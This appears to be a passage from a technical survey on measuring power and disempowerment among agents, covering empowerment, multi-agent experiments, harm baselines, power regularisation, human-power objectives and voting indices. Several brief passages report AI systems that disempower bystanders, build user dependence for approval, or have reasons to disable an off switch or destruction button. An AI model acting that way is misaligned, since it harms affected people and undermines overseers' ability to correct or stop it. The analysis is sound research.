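One useful experiment would keep the ban on sharing a cell but make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell. Blocking would then be the only way for one agent to affect the other. With 31 cells, the baseline correlation would be −1/30, or about −0.03, because the two agents can't both be in the best cell at once. Any difference from this baseline would have to come from the agents blocking each other's movement.

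## Empowerment when several agents act on the same system

In the grid experiments without blocking, the human lost POWER only because each agent's rewards depended on where the other was. Empowerment measures an agent's own power without using rewards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as the common element in the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and a person's money in the bank, all of which give the organism more options.

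An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions can carry into what it later observes:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is what its sensors show afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that it picks action a. H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference, I(A; S), is the *mutual information* between A and S, and its maximum over all choices of p(a) is the *capacity* of the channel from A to S.

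Suppose Ana has a lever with four settings, each of which sends water to a different field. If she uses all four equally often, it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which field is wet, so H(S) is 2 bits. Knowing her choice removes all the uncertainty, so her empowerment is also 2 bits. If two settings water the wheat and the other two water the barley, there are only two distinguishable results, and she has 1 bit. If all four water the same field, she has none. Chance also lowers empowerment. A two-setting lever that waters the wrong field 11% of the time gives her about half a bit instead of 1.

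The maximum covers every way Ana could use the lever, so her empowerment is the same whether she always closes Ben's gate or flips a coin, even though always closing it had no IMPACT on his harvest. Results that an agent can't observe don't count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive any result of this, directly or indirectly, the ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

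### Control without goals

Empowerment and POWER often rank situations in the same order. With independent random rewards, four end states give a POWER of 0.80 and an empowerment of 2 bits, while two end states give a POWER of 0.67 and an empowerment of 1 bit. But when Ana repaired the large pump and Ben could only watch, Ben's POWER was 1, while his empowerment would have been 0.

Empowerment can also be high when the control it measures isn't useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with wide influence over irrelevant things to one that lets the person reach every goal they might have. For example, a panel of a thousand coloured lights would give Ana up to 1,000 bits of empowerment without letting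 her water anything.

Turner and colleagues object that measuring empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look. In one of their small environments, empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never converges as the number grows, whereas POWER converges as the agent becomes more patient. They suggest that measuring empowerment over whole paths instead of end points might avoid such problems.

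### Two switches for one light

When several agents act on the same system, each one's behaviour is part of the others' channels. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ana can decide whether the light is on, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If he flips his switch with probability one half, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever she does, so she has 0 bits. Her loss does not increase Ben's empowerment, and if she flips her switch with probability one half too, he also has 0 bits.

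*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) analyses this case and several others. It finds that agents that share some information about what each will do can reach combinations of control that are impossible if they act independently. For instance, if Ana and Ben take turns, each fully controls the light half the time.

Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents on a row of tiles. Each agent can move left, move right or stay, but neither can enter a tile the other occupies. Both see both agents' final positions. The table gives the maximum information that these positions can carry about the two agents' moves taken together.

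| Starting positions | Acting independently | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2.50 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One free tile between them | 2.92 bits | 3.00 bits |
| Two free tiles between them | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

When two free tiles separate the agents, they can't collide, so each of the nine combinations of moves has a different result. When the agents are on adjacent tiles, four of the nine combinations have the same result, because they leave both agents where they started.

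Blocking alone doesn't cause this loss. If the agents can only move left or right, touching agents still block each other when they move together, but the total is 2 bits, the same as when they are far apart. This is because the four combinations of moves have four different results, including staying put after a collision. An agent loses empowerment when others make the results of its actions harder to tell apart, which is different from stopping it from reaching its goal.

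Other agents can be a source of empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, describe simulated agents that sense only how many others are in each direction. An agent has little empowerment when it is alone, because it senses nothing wherever it goes, or when it is in a dense crowd, because it can't move. Agents evolved to maximise their own empowerment formed structures that kept them close to others but free to move. Salge and colleagues also report that the outcome of selfish maximisation depends heavily on the situation. In some cases one agent can gain only at another's expense, in others all the agents end up with high empowerment, and in others they settle into something like a Nash equilibrium.

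### Other agents as noise

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, worked out how to calculate empowerment for agents that move continuously and affect one another. Their method treats an agent's own actions as a signal sent to its own future, and everyone else's actions as noise on the line:

1. Work out how small changes in each agent's actions would shift every agent's later state, compared with a future in which nobody acts.
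2. Give each agent a budget that limits how strongly it can vary its actions.
3. For one agent, add the sensor noise to the disturbance that the other agents' actions could cause.
4. Divide that agent's budget among its possible ways of acting so that as much information as possible gets through. This step is called *water-filling*, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The water collects where the floor is lowest, and the budget goes to the actions whose effects stand out most clearly from the noise.
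5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each agent in turn until nobody's division changes. The agents have then reached a Nash equilibrium.
6. Let each agent take the action that leads to the highest empowerment for itself, assuming that the others do nothing. Then start again from the new state.

If each agent controls and senses a single quantity, such as an angle, the result of steps 3 to 5 reduces to:

empowerment = ½ log₂( 1 + g²P / (N + h²Q) )

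P is the agent's own budget, and g is how strongly its actions move the quantity it senses. Q is the other agent's budget, and h is how strongly that agent's actions move the same quantity. N is the sensor noise. Because Q appears only in the denominator, a larger Q reduces the first agent's empowerment unless h is zero, whatever the other agent is trying to do.

Suppose Ana and Ben each steer a boat, and a rope joins the two. For each of them, let the signal g²P be 15, the noise N be 1 and the disturbance h²Q from the other boat be 4. Without the rope, each has ½ log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits of empowerment. With it, each has ½ log₂(1 + 15/(1 + 4)) = 1 bit.

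| | Ana's budget | Ben's budget | Ana's empowerment | Ben's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rope | Normal | Normal | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Rope | Normal | Normal | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Rope | Ten times | Normal | 2.48 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Rope | Ten times | Ten times | 1.11 bits | 1.11 bits |

If only Ana's budget grows, she gains 1.48 bits of empowerment and Ben loses 0.78. Her gain comes from her stronger steering and would be just as large if something shielded Ben from that steering, so his loss is a side effect. If both budgets grow tenfold, each agent gains only 0.11 bits, because each one's extra effort adds to the other's noise.

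Ana can also gain without a bigger budget, by removing the disturbance from Ben. Suppose both start with normal budgets. If she ties his rudder in place, her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2 and his falls to 0. If she cuts the rope, both rise from 1 bit to 2. She gains the same amount either way, so maximising her own empowerment gives her no reason to prefer cutting the rope to tying his rudder. As with the generator, the choice between seizure and growth depends on which is easier.

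The disturbance in step 3 is what the other agents could do, whether or not they do it. Suppose Ana dams the stream but leaves the gate open. Ben's empowerment falls immediately, because her possible uses of the gate now count as noise in his water supply. This assumes that moving the gate would also change something she senses, such as the water in her own fields. But his POWER would stay the same if she kept the gate open. The method also leaves out agreements between the agents. If Ben could rely on Ana's promise about the gate, she would no longer add noise to his water supply.

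### When one pendulum holds another down

In Shah and colleagues' first experiment, two agents each twist the hinge of their own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the tips. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle. A single pendulum gives the most empowerment when it points straight up, because a small push there can send it either way, while a hanging pendulum swings back. The experimenters varied how much torque each agent could apply and recorded which pendulums stood up.

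When one agent was much stronger, it tended to stand up and stay upright, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were comparable, both could stand up together. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither agent stood upright. The selfish objective was the same in every run, so the torques determined whether one agent dominated or the two coexisted.

When both pendulums stood, each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent whose pendulum stood alone. This doesn't show that an agent gains from keeping the other's pendulum down, because the comparison is between pairs with different torques. A dominant agent has a weaker neighbour, which disturbs it less wherever the neighbour's pendulum is, and it may also have more torque of its own. Testing for a gain would require keeping both torques fixed and comparing the dominant agent's empowerment when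 the weaker agent's pendulum is up and when it is down.

The stronger agent doesn't plan to dominate either. In step 6 it assumes that the other agent does nothing, so it doesn't anticipate resistance or try to prevent it. It moves towards the position where its own pushes have the most effect, and through the tendon this movement leads it to dominate the other agent. An agent that could foresee the other's moves might find reasons to hold the other down that these agents can't represent, or reasons to cooperate.

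Shah and colleagues then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent now stood up over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it had been too weak to do so when both agents were selfish. Giving the helper more torque widened the range further, whereas a strong selfish neighbour could hold a weak agent down. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work on the reverse objective, in which an agent that minimised a human's empowerment in a two-player game behaved adversarially.

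### A flock that splits in two

The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed on a flat surface. Each agent tends to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours, as in the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking. Shah and colleagues also gave the agents the ability to steer, and each one senses only its own heading.

Without steering, the flock soon lined up in one direction and average empowerment fell steadily, as each agent lost control of its heading to the group. When every agent steered to maximise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and no single agent came to dominate. The higher average doesn't rule out that some agents did worse than they would have without steering.

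The flock is also much more loosely coupled than the pendulums. Agents less than 1.76 units apart affected each other about 700 times as strongly as agents between 1.76 and 3.52 units apart, and beyond that the effect was smaller still. An agent in the flock can move away from a neighbour that disturbs it, but a pendulum can't get away from the tendon. The two experiments don't isolate the effect of coupling, because they also differ in the number of agents and in how they move. The formula does show the effect clearly, since the other agent's strength stops mattering as h goes to zero.

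The result was different in a flock of 100 agents when 99 of them maximised the empowerment of one designated leader, while the leader still maximised its own. The leader moved against the flock, and the others lined up with one another. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others gave up their freedom of direction. So one agent can gain power while the others lose it, without overcoming any resistance, because the others put its power first.

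The result also depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues compare their flock with one built by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents tried to keep open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible. That aim is close to empowerment, but Charlesworth and Turner's agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. Lining up with the others takes away an agent's control of its own heading, but an agent seeking varied views needs neighbours to look at.

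### One empowered agent in a large world

Until recently, researchers could maximise empowerment only in fairly simple settings. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended it to much larger ones by using *skills*, which are different behaviours that an agent can learn. The agent carries out a randomly chosen skill from a given starting point, and a second network predicts from the result which skill was used. If the network can distinguish many skills, the agent has a lot of control from that starting point. The agent then learns to reach such starting points.

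Ji and colleagues tested the method in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off enemies. They defined empowerment over the agent's own inventory. If they had included its health, the agent could also have gained empowerment by learning to control its health, for example by injuring itself.

Without any reward from the game, the agent consistently reached seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements. The best earlier methods based on curiosity or similar internal drives reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it built "houses" out of plants and tables when enemies appeared at night, and it learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Survival was useful to the agent because it could control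 nothing once it died. An agent rewarded only for surviving learned to stay alive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

This is good evidence that an agent can come to gather resources and protect itself without any goal beyond its own control. But the agent learned this in a world with no other agents of its kind. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) describes the original game, Crafter, as having one player and some simple creatures. Cows wander at random and serve as food, while skeletons try to keep the player at a distance and shoot arrows. The game automatically adds and removes zombies and cows to maintain their numbers. None of these creatures builds up an inventory that the agent could take, and Ji and colleagues did not measure how the agent's behaviour harmed them. Killing a zombie disempowers it in a sense, but this is little evidence of how the agent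 would treat another player who also needed wood.

The other two environments contain no opponents. One has a simulated ant and a football, and the other has a mechanical gripper and some blocks. The ant's behavior still hints at what might happen with other agents present. When Ji and colleagues defined the ant's empowerment over everything in the arena, including its own body, it went to the middle, where it could move in any direction and did not need the ball. When they defined empowerment only over the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions.

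In Crafter, an agent that wants control over its own inventory would care about another player only as a threat, a competitor for materials, or someone to take materials from. If its empowerment also covered the other player's inventory, the agent would gain from being able to fill or empty that inventory at will, even if it had no use for the items.

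## Measures of what one agent takes from another

The measures so far describe one agent's power at a time, so what others lose when it gains power has to be worked out separately. Some researchers instead include the other agent's loss in the formula, which requires them to choose a baseline for that agent's power.

### Loss compared with what

Last summer Ben could water ten fields. This summer there is a drought, and Ana has a new dam upstream that stored the spring rain. Ben could water eight fields if she left its gate open all summer, and two if she left it shut. She opens it five days out of six, which gives him enough water for seven.

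| Baseline | Fields Ben could water | Change, now that he has seven |
|---|---|---|
| Last summer | 10 | −3 |
| No Ana and no dam | 6 | +1 |
| Ana never touches the gate, which starts out shut | 2 | +5 |
| Ana tosses a coin each morning to decide | 5 | +2 |
| Ana leaves the gate open all summer | 8 | −1 |

Ben has lost by two of these baselines and gained by the other three.

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to penalise AI systems for side effects, meaning changes that the task didn't call for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that a badly chosen baseline encourages strange behaviour. One such baseline is the starting state, which also makes Ana responsible for the drought. An agent that is penalised for any departure from the starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing things.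 In their example, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes it off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted avoids this, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action only with doing nothing at that moment, and follow both possibilities forward to catch delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that this removes every incentive for an agent to undo its effects, including the useful incentive to prevent delayed damage from its earlier actions.

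"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody switched the agent on, which leaves Ben with six fields, or that the agent is on but idle, which leaves him with two. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction isn't always safe.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, let the baseline vary with the question. They would compare a medicine with a placebo, and negligent treatment with standard clinical practice. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also compare outcomes with a default, and they consider disagreement about the default a feature of their definition. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour that a human doctor would probably have caught, although the system makes fewer mistakes overall. If the family compares the outcome with the human diagnosis,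 and the hospital compares it with what the best available policy could have achieved, they can disagree about whether the patient was harmed even if they agree on every fact.

A baseline can also hide losses by averaging them with gains. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues define:

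expected harm = E[ max(0, utility under the default − actual utility) ]

The formula sets each gain to zero before averaging, so one patient's recovery can't cancel another's death. The main study of disempowerment by AI assistants does not set gains to zero.

### Bystanders to somebody else's assistant

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and colleagues trained an assistant to help one simulated person, the user, while another, the bystander, moved around the same grid. They measured the bystander's loss as:

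D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting for less. Empowerment here is the information that the bystander's moves carry about its position three steps later, calculated without searching for the most informative mix of moves. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

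Their theorem concerns *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's empowerment, now and later, and lower the bystander's by at least δ, both compared with the reference assistant. Let η be how many more times the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant does, with later choices discounted. Let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. If ηδ > ε, the bystander is disempowered. For example, if η = 6 and δ = 0.2 bits, the extra trade-off actions take at least 1.2 bits from the bystander. If ε = 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits overall.

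The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It does not depend on the size of the user's gain, and its proof does not show how often an assistant will find trade-off actions worth choosing. To find out, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5 × 5 grid of walls and boxes, 100 for each of four levels of capability. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal by the shortest route, score a point and get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block their way, and the generator puts some next to the user at the start, so the user needs help.

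In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points. (The paper's caption for these figures has "user" where the text means the bystander.)

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
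|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

These rates are less alarming than they look, because the definition counts any shortfall, however small. An assistant whose effect on the bystander was pure noise would still score about 50%, and most of the rates are near that. The clear exceptions are the 96%, 27% and 31% rates. The two low rates mean that the bystander usually did at least as well as with the random assistant. The table clearly shows that the assistant's objective matters. The two objectives gave similar rates for the assistants with bodies, but very different rates for the more capable assistants on the same layouts.

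### Why more capability did not always mean more harm

Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to hurt the bystander. That would explain why the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% for assistants that maximise the user's empowerment. The rate barely changed for assistants that pursue one inferred goal, which have less use for the extra freedom.

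They explain the effect of freezing by how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. The assistant that pursues the user's goal treats them as interference, which freezing the bystander removes. The other assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it gains little from freezing anyone. Its fall from 31% to 27% is too small to distinguish from chance.

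The baseline may also explain part of the pattern. If the random assistant has the same abilities as the trained one, then at the highest level it freezes the bystander at random moments. A more capable random assistant is more disruptive, so a trained assistant can more easily look harmless by comparison. Measuring each bystander's empowerment with no assistant present would show how much of the pattern comes from the baseline.

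Whether a recorded episode counts as disempowerment also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode, which is a loss for the bystander by almost any standard. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The measure counts this omission as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, although the bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

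The estimate Yang and colleagues use also differs from the definition. The definition has all agents follow their actual policies, but the estimate has all the other agents, including the assistant, move at random for three steps. The estimate therefore accounts for a box already in the bystander's way, but not for an assistant that would move one there as soon as the bystander approached.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more of its goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The sum gives the two people equal weight,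 and the researchers note that there is no obvious way to choose the weights.

### What a person can still guarantee

Ben may also care about what Ana could do to him next summer. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) measures a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the AI system does. Ben has water for seven fields but can guarantee only two. Oberman connects this measure to the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person is kind.

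Oberman measures an AI system's power by how far it could move the world from the course it would otherwise have taken. A system that could wreck everything has power that matters, even if it could not achieve anything worthwhile.

A person's loss since the start then has three parts:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for help

Displacement is the fall in what the person could achieve alone, which for Ben is 10 − 6 = 4. His lost guarantee is the difference between what he could achieve alone now and what he can guarantee with Ana there, 6 − 2 = 4. The credit is what he gets beyond the guarantee, 7 − 2 = 5. His loss is therefore 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, the same as in the comparison with last summer. The formula also has the same weakness as that comparison, because Oberman intends displacement to capture how far the AI system has steered the world, but Ben's displacement comes entirely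 from the drought.

Oberman applies the measure to an AI adviser that can only talk. The person follows its advice in some fraction of their actions, and that fraction changes as they interact. A larger fraction can only widen what the adviser can bring about and lower what the person can guarantee. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, and that when the person ignores the advice, they act as if they hadn't heard it. Under these assumptions, the adviser's influence consists of the person's reliance on it, so the adviser can gain influence only if the person relies on it more.

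Whether the adviser seeks that influence depends on its reward and on how long the relationship lasts. If it is rewarded with approval each round, and people approve more when they rely on it more, then a slightly less helpful answer that builds dependence reduces approval now but increases it later. In Oberman's numerical example, the best strategy includes no such answers in 15-round sessions but does include them in 16-round sessions. Short sessions with a memory reset can therefore remove the incentive, and an outside limit on influence limits how much of the guarantee can be lost. Neither measure reverses changes that the adviser has already brought about in the world.

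### How much damage one agent could do

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure the power that one agent has over another. Agent j's power over agent i is the amount that i would lose if j did its worst for a single step and then went back to normal:

power of j over i = (r + E[U]) − min over j's actions of (r′ + E[U′])

Here r is i's reward for the current step and U its total reward afterwards, if everyone behaves as usual. The terms r′ and U′ are the same quantities when j takes some other action at this step. Their small example is a game in which each player can trust, defend or attack:

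| Your choice | Payoff if the other trusts | Payoff if the other defends | Payoff if the other attacks | Other's power over you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defend | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the other player normally trusts. Attacking gives the attacker a payoff of 0, so the power in this game is an ability the other player has no reason to use. Li and Dennis multiply this power by a weight λ and subtract it from the agent's payoff. Trusting is then worth 3 − 3λ and defending 2, so an agent prefers to defend when λ exceeds ⅓.

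Li and Dennis tested this *power regularisation* in a cooking game with two agents that share every reward. The agents do best when one of them uses a nearby shared pot, but the other can ruin a soup there by adding the wrong ingredient. Each also has a private pot further away. Agents trained only on the task earned about 105 points. Agents that were also penalised for power earned about 94, roughly 10% less, and each agent's power over the other fell by about 60%. In a version where a wrong ingredient causes an explosion that loses 100,000 points, the better of two training methods cut this power from six figures to under 150, again with about 10% less reward. So one agent can have great power over another even when they share the same goal. Li and Dennis did not test agents whose goals differ.

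Their measure records vulnerability rather than loss. If we treat a whole summer as one step, Ana's power over Ben is 8 − 2 = 6 when she normally leaves the gate open. If she normally keeps it shut, she is already doing her worst, so her power over him is zero.

The penalty also protects whichever agent receives it. An AI system that was penalised for other agents' power over it would have a reason to disable its own off switch. To protect people, a designer would have to penalise the system's power over them instead.

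### Adding up people's power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham go further, and propose that an AI system should have people's power as its whole objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they combine everyone's power at one moment, measured in bits as before, into:

P = −log₂( sum over people of 2^(−ξ × bits) )

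ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. When ξ is 1, someone who can choose with certainty among k goals adds 1/k to the sum, and the AI system tries to keep the sum small. Take again the case where Ana and Ben have seed for four crops each:

| What happens | Ana's crops | Ben's crops | Sum of 1/k | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| They pool their seed | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
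| Ana finds new seed | 8 | 4 | 0.375 | 1.42 |
| Ana takes Ben's seed | 8 | 1 | 1.125 | −0.17 |

A plain sum of bits would fall only from 4 to 3 if Ana took the seed. Heitzig and Potham wanted a measure that penalizes this more heavily, because their main worry is disempowerment. They require that P rises when power shifts from a stronger person to a weaker one, and that it stays the same when an all-powerful person is added. They prove that only this formula, with ξ still to be chosen, meets these and some more technical requirements.

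They also wanted to protect a person's last choice. Suppose ξ is 1, Ana and Ben have two options each, and Ben loses one of his. Nothing Ana gains can make up for his loss, because his term alone is now 1, which was the sum of both terms before. But the protection fails when more people benefit. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Cutting one person to a single option and giving the others five each lowers the sum to 1.4, so P rises. Protecting one person against gains to k others requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 33 for eight billion people.

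The system combines P over all future moments, giving extra weight to moments when people have little power. It favours actions with high scores without always choosing the highest, in case the formula misses something important about power. In a small test with one simulated person behind a locked door, the system learned in all five runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because the test involved only one person, it could not show how the system would divide power between people.

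P does not include the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham note that the system might gain far more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use, and they call it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too. They also find that such a system would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. An objective based only on human power can therefore lead the system to take away one of people's powers over it.

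### Blocking, omission and being outgrown

Suppose Ana shuts the gate on Ben's water. Or suppose a tree falls across his channel and Ana, who could easily clear it, leaves it there. Or suppose she buys a rain tank and his water supply stays the same. The measures disagree about which of these to count against her:

| Measure | Ana shuts the gate | Ana leaves the tree | Ana buys a tank |
|---|---|---|---|
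| Ben's loss compared with random behaviour | Counts | Counts, if random behaviour might have cleared it | Doesn't count |
| Ben's loss compared with inaction | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Ben's lost guarantee | Counts as soon as she can shut it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Ana's one-step power over Ben | Counts only while she normally leaves it open | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
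| Aggregate human power | Counts | Counts, since clearing it would score higher | Doesn't count, and the total rises |

None of them counts the tank, because it doesn't affect Ben's water. But the tank would still take away his chance of winning the auction for a third plot, which goes to whoever has the larger harvest. Heitzig and Potham's measure would include this loss if owning the plot were among Ben's possible goals. Yang and colleagues' measure could not, because it covers only where the bystander can be three steps later.

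## Voting power indices: power that depends on everyone else

In the auction, Ben lost his chance of winning because Ana's harvest grew while his stayed the same size. Similarly, the power of ten votes depends on how many votes everyone else has and how many a proposal needs to pass. Since the 1940s, researchers have developed *voting power indices* to measure this power, mostly to check whether councils and electoral systems treat their members fairly.

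Voting power indices are defined on a *simple game*, which is a formal description of a voting body. Any group of voters who might vote yes together is a *coalition*, and the rules determine whether each coalition wins or loses. Adding a member to a winning coalition never makes it lose. In the most familiar kind of simple game, each voter has a fixed number of votes, and a coalition wins if its total reaches a *quota*.

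### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

Suppose Ana has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Carl has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Ana can pass a proposal if either of the others joins her. Ben and Carl together have only 50 votes, so they can't pass one without her. Ben therefore has no more voting power than Carl, even though he has 48 more votes.

Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, measured a person's voting power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that person could change the outcome by voting differently. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so:

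absolute Banzhaf index = (ways the others can vote that make this voter decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Ben and Carl can vote in four ways, and Ana is decisive in all of them except when both vote no, so her index is 3/4. Ben is decisive only when Ana votes yes and Carl votes no, so his index is 1/4. Carl's is also 1/4. The *normalised* Banzhaf index divides each figure by their total, 5/4. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), a history of the field, reports that Banzhaf's followers added this step. It also reports that Lionel Penrose, a geneticist, had proposed an equivalent of the absolute index in 1946, but hardly anyone remembered it.

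*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, 1954) introduced the Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on the orders in which voters can join a coalition. In each order, the *pivotal* voter is the one whose arrival turns the coalition from losing to winning. A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Ana, Ben and Carl can join in six orders. Ben is pivotal only in the order Ana, Ben, Carl, and Carl only in the order Ana, Carl, Ben. Ana is pivotal in the other four.

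| Voter | Votes | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 4/6 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Ben | 49 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Carl | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Once the others' votes are fixed, a decisive voter has one bit of empowerment over the result, and any other voter has none. A voter's absolute Banzhaf index is the average of this empowerment over all the ways the others could vote.

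### Growing into a dictator

Now suppose the three farmers set up a water board that gives each farmer one vote for every field they can water. At first each can water two fields, and a proposal needs more than half of all the votes to pass. Ana then starts collecting rain from her own roof, so she can water more fields. Ben and Carl can still water two each.

| Ana's fields | Votes needed | Who can pass a proposal | Absolute Banzhaf (Ana, Ben, Carl) | Shapley–Shubik (Ana, Ben, Carl) |
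|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | Any two | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | Any two | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | Ana with either of the others | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 5 | 5 of 9 | Ana alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Ana's third field changes nobody's voting power, because Ben and Carl can still outvote her. Her fourth gives her a veto, and the winning coalitions are now the same as when she had 50 votes out of 100. Her fifth makes her a *dictator*, meaning she wins alone and nobody can win without her, so a sixth would add nothing to her voting power.

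This is growth if we measure own power in fields, but it can't be if we measure influence over the board, because Ana can pass proposals alone only if Ben and Carl can't stop her. They have lost all their influence, although she took nothing from them and may only have wanted a bigger harvest. So an agent that only builds can still disempower others. It may also become able to seize things with little effort. For example, if the board divides up the stream, Ana can now vote herself Ben's share of the water.

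The loss depends on the rule that ties votes to fields. With one vote per farm, all three farmers would keep an absolute index of 1/2 however large Ana's farm became. If every proposal needed all three farmers, Ben and Carl would keep their vetoes. Real institutions also use different rules: shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares, while members of a club usually have one vote each. In contests over resources, strength can decide outcomes as votes do here, even though no one agreed to such a rule.

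Ben and Carl could also regain their influence by watering more fields. With three fields each, they would have six of the eleven votes, enough to outvote Ana's five, and everyone's absolute index would return to 1/2. But they would need more fields than before to have the same influence.

### How the index can decide the answer

When Ana goes from two fields to five, she gains 2/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and the other two lose 1/3 each, so the total stays the same. On the absolute Banzhaf index, she gains 1/2 and the other two lose 1/2 each, so the total falls from 1.5 to 1.

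The gains and losses in the first case balance because of how the index is defined, not because of anything particular to the water board. Every order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' Shapley–Shubik scores always add up to 1, and nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The same is true of the normalised Banzhaf index, which divides each voter's score by the total. Neither index can therefore be used to test whether one agent's gain is another's loss, because their definitions guarantee it.

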